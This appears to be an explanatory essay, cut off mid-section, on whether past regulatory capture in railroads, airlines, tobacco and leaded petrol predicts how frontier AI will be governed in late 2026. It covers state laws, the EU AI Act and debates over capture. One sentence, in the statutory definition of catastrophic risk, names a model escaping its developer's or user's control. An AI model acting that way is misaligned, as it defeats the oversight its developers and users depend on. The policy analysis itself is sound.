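# Whether the history of industry regulation and capture predicts how AI will be governed

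## Regulation, capture and the rules for AI in late 2026

Regulation is a government's use of binding rules, backed by penalties, to control what companies do. In the United States, its modern form began with the railroads. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and later extended federal oversight to finance, communications, energy and transport. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sketches this history before turning to AI. The regulated companies argued over the rules, sued over them, hired people who had written them, and in some cases ended up better off with the rules than without. People have used this history to predict how governments will control AI, and have reached opposite conclusions. Whether it supports any of their predictions depends on what happened in the older industries and on whether an AI company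 is enough like a railroad or a drug maker for the comparison to hold.

Legislators are already making choices that depend on whether the history of industry regulation and capture predicts how AI will be governed. Illinois has ordered yearly audits of the largest AI developers and left the developers to hire and pay the auditors. California is about to decide who may count as an independent verifier of AI risk. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI. Such an organization is a private body, funded by the industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that the American model for such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, functions only because a federal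 agency supervises it under nearly a century of securities law.

Advice on compulsory audits can differ widely depending on which kind of capture people expect. People who think large companies usually turn rules against smaller rivals will worry that an audit is too expensive, while those who think industries usually keep their regulators weak will worry more that it is too cheap and lenient to find anything. Both groups can cite real cases, and a legislator drafting the audit clause will struggle to satisfy both.

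### How a regulator works

Governments usually regulate because a company's activity harms people who never dealt with it, or because buyers cannot see the danger in what they buy. Suppose a country depends on ferries. Passengers cannot judge whether a hull is sound, and an operator who skimps on repairs can charge less than one who does not. So the legislature passes a statute that creates an agency, gives it a budget and orders it to keep ferries reasonably safe. The statute leaves most of the details to the agency, since few legislators know how many life rafts a boat with 300 passengers needs.

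The agency settles such details by rulemaking. In the United States it normally publishes a draft, takes written comments from anyone, responds to the important ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. Most of the commenters are ferry companies. Inspectors then board the boats and read the maintenance records. An operator who breaks the rule may get a warning or a fine, or lose its licence. An operator can also challenge a rule in court, where a judge may strike it down if it goes beyond the statute or the agency cannot justify it.

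This process is slow. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that so many procedures have accumulated that agencies avoid rulemaking altogether and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which outsiders find harder to follow. He counts this among his reasons against writing special laws for new technologies at all. Operators can also try to influence each stage. They can lobby legislators over the wording of the statute or the size of the agency's budget, submit large numbers of comments on proposed rules, build relationships with inspectors and appeal fines.

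### Capture and its two directions

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The industry can steer regulation in either of two directions, which lead to very different rules.

Suppose the three largest ferry companies, which already own spare boats, persuade the agency to require every operator to keep a reserve vessel ready in port. Passengers are hardly any safer, but a newcomer who can afford only one boat can no longer open a route. The incumbents, or established companies, have used a strict rule to shut out competitors.

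Now suppose the agency's engineers find that loaded ferries capsize too easily, and they draft a stability test. The companies persuade the agency to postpone the test for two years, then for three more, and finally to replace it with a form on which each operator vouches for its own boats. This is corrosive capture, which weakens, delays or removes rules. A single rule can combine both kinds of capture. If only operators with ten years' service may vouch for their own boats, the incumbents escape inspection while a newcomer still has to pay for it.

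Regulatory capture does not require bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that a few companies with a great deal at stake will organize to influence the rules, while millions of consumers who each have little at stake will not. Carvão and colleagues list some ordinary channels of influence: the industry knows more than the regulator, staff move between the two (the revolving door), and companies influence which problems come up for decision.

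But influence alone is not capture. A ferry company that sends the agency a report on the cost of life rafts is lobbying, but the agency may learn something from it. If the agency changes the rule because the company's figures were right, the public has lost nothing. Agreement between regulator and industry does not prove capture either. A careful operator loses passengers when another company's ferry sinks, so it may sincerely favour strict inspection. To show that a rule was captured, a critic must identify a rule that would have served the public better and show that the industry's actions account for the difference. Both steps are difficult, which is why the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has set a demanding standard of proof for claims of capture.

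Politicians are less careful with the idea of capture. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois AI law in July 2026, he said there was no federal law because many in Washington "are captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. That may be true, but Congress also fails to pass laws because its members disagree or run out of time, and outsiders can't tell which happened from the lack of a law alone.

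### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Statutes need a measurable threshold, so California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

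California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has become dangerous, how it responds if so, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, roughly every three months, send a state office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no safety standard of its own and gives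 no official the power to hold back a model. Instead, the state can penalize a company for violating the standard the company wrote for itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

A second California law, SB 813, does not require developers to do anything. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described its audit scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risk. The agency must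 convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Hiring an auditor may help a developer that is later sued over harm, because an audit done to a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, often word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat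 violations. The larger difference is that New York will have an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting duties. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they operate a frontier model in the state, and must each pay a share of its costs, as assessed by the department. Of the state laws, this one most resembles the ferry agency.

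The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds an outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. In large part, that means complying with the developer's own framework, so an auditor could pass a company that follows a poor one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days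 of receiving it. Dougherty (2026) reported that state lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40 percent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. One House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Its effect would depend largely on whether it preempted, or displaced, state laws on the same matter. SB 53,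 by its own terms, gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treats a federal standard under the new Congress only as a possibility. Meanwhile, the general law of fraud, injury and contract applies to developers as it does to everyone else, and Dickinson thinks it rarely needs additions. The executive branch also has its own powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which let it forbid or license transfers of technology to foreigners, to make the frontier developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models for some weeks.

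The EU AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that place models on the European market. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The law presumes that this category begins at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU has delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and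 credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Four forecasts

One forecast is that regulation will protect the largest AI companies. Compliance costs that are minor for them can keep small rivals out of the market, so the largest companies will come to welcome the rules and help write them.

Another view is that the industry will keep AI rules weak. On this view, companies with money and most of the technical knowledge will delay or weaken strict rules, and if a state insists on them, the companies will seek a milder federal law to override them.

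A more hopeful view is that capture can be prevented and that AI can get effective safety regulation, as some earlier industries did. On this view, the outcome depends heavily on how the regulation is designed, including who pays the regulator and whether outsiders can check the industry's claims.

Another forecast is that national security will override ordinary regulation. On this view, governments will come to treat the most capable models as strategic assets, and security officials will decide what developers may release and to whom.

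## The view that regulation will protect the largest AI companies

People who expect AI rules to protect the largest developers rely on an economic theory from the 1960s and 1970s and on a small set of cases, above all the American airlines. Several economists, most of them connected with the University of Chicago, tried to explain why democracies often keep rules that raise prices, even though such rules hurt far more voters than they help. They concluded that regulation usually serves the companies under it.

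### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson supplied the first step of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Successful lobbying benefits a whole group, including members who did not contribute, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Four companies can usually overcome this problem, because one of them may gain enough from a new rule to pay for the whole campaign alone, and all of them can see who isn't contributing. Among ten million customers, no one gains enough to pay for a campaign alone, and they can't see who isn't contributing.

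*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of its examples is the quota that then limited oil imports into the United States, which Stigler thought cost Americans $5 billion a year or more. Shared among some 200 million people, that is about $25 each. Someone who spent a week studying oil policy and writing to Congress would lose more than that in time, even if the campaign succeeded, while a refiner with a valuable quota had every reason to keep a lobbyist in Washington. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey.

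Politicians grant industries' requests because a representative who refuses ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging, while the voters who benefited from the refusals will barely notice.

### Why an industry prefers barriers to cash

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Money has the drawback of attracting new firms. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry as a quota that cost the public twice that amount, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery that opened. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulators will often slow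 the growth of new firms as well. The forecast that regulation will protect the largest AI companies applies this hypothesis to frontier developers.

Stigler's evidence came largely from trucking. Around 1930, trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads, and every state limited their weight. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. These factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This looks like a contest between farmers and railroads, although an honest highway engineer would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. It is harder to justify the rules in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving a single railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds,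 but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railroad, could carry only 7,000. The federal government later began licensing interstate trucking firms, and the number operating fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 17,000 in 1955, even though they hauled far more freight.

One of Stigler's findings weakens the forecast that regulation will protect the largest AI companies. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Small firms also have votes and allies in Congress, so they often do better in politics than they would in the market. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that regulation will favour an industry as a whole, but showing that it will favour the industry's largest members requires a further argument.

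### The politician's trade-off

Stigler wrote as if one group won an auction and took everything. But regulators often forced companies to do things they hated. Railroads, for instance, had to go on running passenger trains that lost money, the kind of awkward fact that the legal scholar Richard Posner raised against simple capture theories. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, rebuilt the theory around a politician who wants the largest possible majority, M:

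M = n·f − (N − n)·h

There are N voters, and n of them gain from the regulation. The net probability that a winner supports the politician is f, and the net probability that a loser opposes him is h. Both depend on how much each person stands to win or lose. Each winner's gain is the money transferred to the group, minus what the group spends on campaigning and organizing, all divided by n. A bigger winning group has more votes, but each member gains less. As the transfer grows, each extra dollar wins less support and provokes more opposition, and the politician stops when another dollar would lose as much support as it wins. At that point, the industry has collected less than a perfect private cartel could extract.

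In a simplified numerical version of this trade, suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is (P − 20)(100 − P). Consumer surplus, the value buyers place on the product minus what they pay, is (100 − P)²/2. The politician sets the price that maximizes profit plus b times consumer surplus, where b measures how much voters' anger counts relative to a dollar of industry profit. Setting the derivative to zero gives P = (120 − 100b)/(2 − b).

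| Weight on consumers (b) | Price | Units sold | Industry profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

When b is 0, customers never punish the politician, who sets the price a monopolist would choose, which is complete capture. When b is 1, the politician values a dollar for customers as much as a dollar of profit and sets the price at cost, as competition would.

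In the middle row, the price falls by 13.3, which reduces the industry's profit by only 178 and gives buyers another 622. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut barely reduces the industry's profit, so a politician who fears the voters even slightly will make one. The industry still keeps a profit of 1,422 that competition would have eliminated, so a regulator who sometimes rules against the companies may still be protecting them.

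That flexibility is also a weakness, because any price between 20 and 60 fits some value of b, and nobody can observe b directly. The theory can be tested only with separate evidence of what prices and entry would have been without the regulator, which is why its supporters rely so heavily on the airlines.

### Airlines, railroads and cigarettes

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Sixteen large "trunk" carriers held rights at the start. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not admitted any new ones, and a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that the board had rejected all 79 companies that applied to enter between 1950 and 1974. By then mergers had reduced the sixteen to eleven. The economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the board in its last years of full power, wrote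 in *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (1986) that the industry had spent forty years in a "protectionist hothouse".

The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares it controlled with fares it didn't, a better comparison than most cases of capture allow. In the mid-1970s, a passenger could fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about $19. Flying from Chicago to Minneapolis, nearly the same distance but across a state line, cost about $39. In 1971, after more than three years of lawsuits from established carriers, Southwest Airlines began flying between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and a similar gap opened in Texas. The big airlines attributed California's low fares to good weather and heavy traffic. Those advantages were real, but much of the saving came from fuller planes with more seats, which any airline could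 have copied.

The railroads are a more disputed case. Before 1887 they repeatedly agreed to share traffic and hold up rates, but the agreements kept collapsing because members cheated. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad executives therefore wanted the federal government to stop the cheating that they could not stop themselves. The Elkins Act of 1903 supports his argument, because railroad men helped write it and it banned the secret rebates that large shippers extracted from railroads. The legal historian William Novak replied in 2014 that this reading leaves out the reformers. Farmers, merchants and state legislatures had fought the railroads for decades, and reformers favoured commissions partly because private interests had corrupted the legislatures.

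Novak is more convincing about the beginning of railroad regulation. The 1887 law banned the traffic-sharing agreements that the railroads wanted to protect, and the companies went on to win fifteen of the sixteen cases about the new commission's decisions that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. They would hardly have needed to fight those cases if they had controlled the commission. Kolko's thesis fits the later decades better. When trucks threatened the railroads, Congress put trucks under the same commission in 1935, which, in Peltzman's view, preserved the railroads' stake in regulation. By 1971 economists often complained that the commission favoured the railroads, which Stigler thought was as pointless as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries.

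In the most recent of the three cases, Philip Morris, the largest American tobacco company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, after the industry had spent decades casting doubt on the science of smoking. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising do less harm to a brand that everyone already knows, and the maker of a new cigarette must get the agency's permission or show that the product is substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007. In *Actually, Obama sided with Big Tobacco* (2026), the columnist Timothy Carney used the company's support to attack the blogger Matt Yglesias, who had presented the law as a victory over the industry. Public-health groups also supported the law, and both writers could be partly right, because a law can reduce smoking and still protect the market leader's share of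 the remaining sales.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and fixed costs

The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because legal sellers had to close for the day. The two groups never needed to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them for it. Both groups also wanted the law to stay in force, which made it easier for politicians to keep their supporters happy.

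Yandle's theory is most useful for explaining the form a rule takes, because sincere campaigners often care mainly that there is a rule, while companies with money at stake read the details. Environmentalists in the 1970s wanted cleaner air, and power plants could have achieved much of this by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal preferred a rule that made new plants install expensive scrubbers whatever they burned, and Congress enacted that rule in 1977.

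People who hold this view most often point to costs that are the same whatever the size of the business. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes an essay in which Peltzman pointed out that even rules with real health or safety benefits can restrict competition this way. Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small inventors can. He also blamed the compliance costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, for the exit of many smaller banks.

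Suppose an AI audit, including paperwork, costs $2 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.004 percent of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 percent and might decide to leave the industry.

### The forecast for AI

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the idea "cozy crony capitalism". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of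 "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The charge became much more common in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. According to Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, and Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Ann Coulter titled her piece for The American Conservative *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026). Carney, who has long made similar arguments about other industries, wrote in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026) that only the uninformed assume big business wants to be left alone, and warned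 of an alliance between big AI companies and government in *Big AI teams up with Big Government* (2026). Not all critics oppose regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump foolish to say that AI needed no rules, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

Some of the critics also have a stake in the outcome. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. By Olson's logic, they too belong to a small group that stands to gain a lot, in this case from fewer rules. They may still be right about the effects of a licence, but their sincerity deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

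A developer may want strict rules for the same reason as the careful ferry operator, though *Regulatory Capture*, a Hardcore Software newsletter post, treats any well-placed company that begs for regulation as attempting capture. The important question is how each kind of rule would affect competitors, and critics point to three main kinds that could hurt them.

Licensing is the form of AI regulation closest to the old airline regime, though how close depends on what the applicant must prove. A new airline had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, which let the established carriers argue that the public already had enough flights. An applicant for an AI licence might have to show only that a model had passed certain tests. When Congress opened the airline market in 1978, it kept safety certification for every carrier, and new airlines still entered. Licensing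 therefore threatens competition much more if the licensing body can consider the state of the market, or if the leading companies help to write tests that suit their own models.

Thresholds based on computing power are meant to spare small companies, and at present they largely do. The heavier state duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $2 million audit would cost less than half a percent of that. Erickson nevertheless predicts that a federal approval process tied to model size would suit Anthropic and stop start-ups. The argument is unconvincing for a start-up that trains small models, because it would never reach the threshold. It is stronger for a challenger that wants to grow into a frontier developer, which would face the whole burden just as it became a serious rival. Stigler similarly observed that regulators tend to slow the growth of new firms.

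Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could shut out competitors more completely than other rules. Suppose a law requires every developer to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A company that sells access through its own servers can comply, but one that has published its model's trained parameters cannot, because thousands of people already hold copies. The law would effectively ban open release without mentioning it. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, and estimates that its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In Hallas's *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026), critics warn that the safety campaign aims to sideline American companies that favour more open models. The requirement also has a real safety purpose, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is on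 other people's computers. It would therefore win support from both the "Baptists", who want safety, and the "bootleggers", who want less competition.

Erickson's strongest point is that Amodei, in his essay, asks Congress for transparency and outside audits but never mentions product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. An audit costs roughly the same for every company, while liability grows with what a product does, so liability would burden the leading companies more. An omission from one essay is weak evidence of motive. AI companies' lobbying record is better evidence, and it is more mixed than this forecast suggests.

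In Dickinson's version of the forecast, companies can benefit from regulation without scheming, just by showing up and explaining how things work. He thinks people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and that hurried special laws entrench whoever leads the market at the time.

### Why Congress freed the airlines

In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines over the objections of most of the large carriers, although United, the biggest, supported the change. In 1980 it deregulated trucking, despite fierce resistance from the trucking companies and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. If industries acquire regulation and politicians supply it for votes and money, neither deregulation should have happened. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* contrasts the economists' account with one that the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave in 1985.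 Derthick and Quirk agreed that the industries had captured their agencies, but argued that politicians then exposed the protection in public hearings, and that reformers such as Kahn took over the agencies and dismantled it from inside.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to defend the theory. As Baily (1989) recounts in *Summary of the Papers*, Peltzman argued that protection ends when it is no longer worth much to those it protects. The airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed by adding flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent by the early 1970s. Until the late 1960s, regulation had given the companies and their workers extra returns of about 10 percent of revenue, but the empty seats reduced these returns, and Peltzman thought the companies had little left to defend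 by 1978.

In the earlier example, this could change a politician's decision. With b at 0.5 and a regulated price of 46.7, opening the market would lower the price to 20, eliminate the industry's profit of 1,422 and gain consumers 1,778. At half weight, the consumers' gain counts for only 889, so the politician keeps the rules. If rivalry over service then raises the cost of each unit from 20 to 40 by adding extras that customers don't value, profit at the regulated price drops to 356. Competition could still lower the price to 20 by eliminating the extras, so consumers would gain as much as before. Their weighted gain of 889 now exceeds the industry's loss, so the politician deregulates, despite giving consumers no more weight than before.

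Peltzman's theory fit the other industries fairly well but unevenly. It fit railroads well, since regulation had become unprofitable for them by the early 1970s and they ended up supporting its removal. It did not fit trucking, where unionized workers earned a wage premium of more than 30 percent that was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. He judged that the older public-interest view better explained long-distance telephones, because microwave transmission had made competition possible where a single cable network used to make sense. When he presented his work, the economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed even his good cases. They replied that the gains from regulation had been rising in the airlines, and that the railroads had been losing money for years before anyone deregulated them. If they were right about the airlines, the theory fails in the industry its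 supporters cite most.

Peltzman had seen for himself how much timing matters. In ProMarket (2021), he recalled working for President Nixon's economic advisers in 1971 on a plan to open trucking and railroads to more competition. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, summoned the officials and told them that most members of Congress had truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts, and the plan went no further. Four years later, as president, Ford made transport deregulation his economic advisers' highest priority. Inflation was rising by then and the government was paying for bankrupt railroads, so politicians had more to gain from falling freight prices than from the truckers' support.

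The objection therefore weakens the forecast but doesn't defeat it. Politicians can take protection away from powerful companies when voters are angry enough or when the protection has lost its value, but airline passengers waited forty years for that to happen. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that Stigler's article exaggerated the power of business over regulators, and Peltzman himself now makes a narrower claim, conceding that industries often, "perhaps mainly", resist new regulation when it arrives. Their influence comes afterwards, when they are the ones dealing with the agency every week.

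In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Carney places the danger earlier, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture these rules because it created them. If Carney is right, the evidence will be in who drafted the laws. On Peltzman's view, a law could pass over the companies' objections and still serve them, so the evidence would be in less prominent places, such as the California working groups where engineers from competing AI companies will help decide what counts as a competent audit.

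## The view that the industry will keep AI rules weak

A rival forecast starts from Peltzman's concession that industries often resist new regulation when it arrives. A company without a regulator has little reason to want one, since it would bring compliance costs. On this view, AI companies will praise safety in general and oppose most of the laws meant to secure it. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives California's SB 1047 as an example. The 2024 bill would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on only the largest developers, for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

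### How an industry wears a rule down

Corrosive capture usually takes several moves, which the ferry agency's stability test can illustrate. The companies first contest the evidence by hiring naval architects who think the capsize data come from too few boats. Because the agency must justify a new rule, the companies only have to keep the question open, not prove that their ferries are safe. Then they offer a voluntary code, which lets a busy legislator tell constituents that someone is dealing with the problem. If the agency presses on, the companies delay the rulemaking with requests for further studies, and later with lawsuits. If one harbour town loses patience and sets its own strict test, they ask the national legislature for a milder rule that overrides it. If a strict rule survives all of this, they can still weaken its enforcement by persuading legislators to fund only two inspectors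 for 400 boats.

The companies can profit from delaying a rule even if they never defeat it. If the test would cost them $50 million a year, a $5 million campaign that delays it by three years leaves them $145 million better off, even if the test takes full effect in the fourth. Companies can also agree on delay more easily than on a barrier to entry. A large ferry company and a small one would disagree about a rule requiring a reserve vessel, but both save money while there is no rule.

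Companies can also make any of these moves in good faith. Early evidence is often thin, and one national rule may well make more sense than forty local ones. A critic needs to know what the companies believed at the time to tell corrosive capture from ordinary disagreement, and companies rarely publish that. The tobacco industry is the main exception, because lawsuits eventually made its internal documents public.

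### Tobacco, 1953 to 1998

By late 1953, two studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. On 14 and 15 December, the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* says they feared their industry would not survive. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the firm's head, John Hill, with persuading them to support science instead of shunning it, because their money could give more prominence to researchers who still doubted the link. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill's firm ran, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

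The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, an account in the industry's archive, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans. The companies questioned the cancer findings and promised to pay for impartial research. Fifteen years later, someone at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy more openly, writing "Doubt is our product" in a memo quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*.

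In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health officer, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies adopted a voluntary advertising code that spring. The Federal Trade Commission wanted a blunt warning on every packet and in every advertisement, but in 1965 Congress passed a weaker law. It required packets to say only that smoking "may be hazardous", barred the commission for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements, and prevented states from requiring a different label. The industry had to accept a warning, but the law protected it from stricter rules by the commission and the states.

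Voluntary codes remained useful to tobacco companies for decades. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the companies knew their codes on marketing and labelling did not work. The companies promoted the codes anyway, to avoid binding rules and keep their access to governments. British children still saw plenty of tobacco marketing after the industry agreed to restrict it.

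In the 1980s American cities began to ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces. The tobacco industry struggled to stop them because it had to fight in hundreds of places at once, against councillors who lived among their voters. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could not win locally, so it tried to move the decision to the states. There it typically supported a mild law on indoor smoking that also barred cities from passing anything stricter. Florida adopted such a law in 1985, and well over a dozen states had one by the end of the 1990s. The tactic sometimes failed. In 1994 Philip Morris funded Proposition 188, a California ballot measure that would have replaced the state's many local ordinances with a looser statewide rule, and about 70 percent of voters rejected it.

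When states proposed strict rules, tobacco companies often fought them through others. Massachusetts wanted manufacturers to disclose cigarette ingredients. *Hiding in the Shadows* shows how Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to make the opposition look local and broad. The paper also describes the company polling the public to find out which other industries would be the most useful allies.

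Federal agencies, meanwhile, had almost no tobacco rules to enforce. Congress exempted tobacco from the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, tobacco companies sued and eventually won in the Supreme Court. Congress did not give the agency that authority until 2009, when it did so with Philip Morris's support, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

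The companies suffered their worst defeat in the courts, where state attorneys general sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on marketing, and close both their trade institute and the successor to Hill's research committee. By then the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 42 percent in 1965 to 24 percent, so the campaign of doubt had not prevented people from learning the truth. But it had postponed binding rules for decades, while millions of people took up smoking.

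### Leaded petrol, 1925 to 2021

Leaded petrol is a purer case of an industry controlling the evidence. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1923 the company and its partners began selling petrol containing it. In October 1924 five workers who made the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales until the conference had met.

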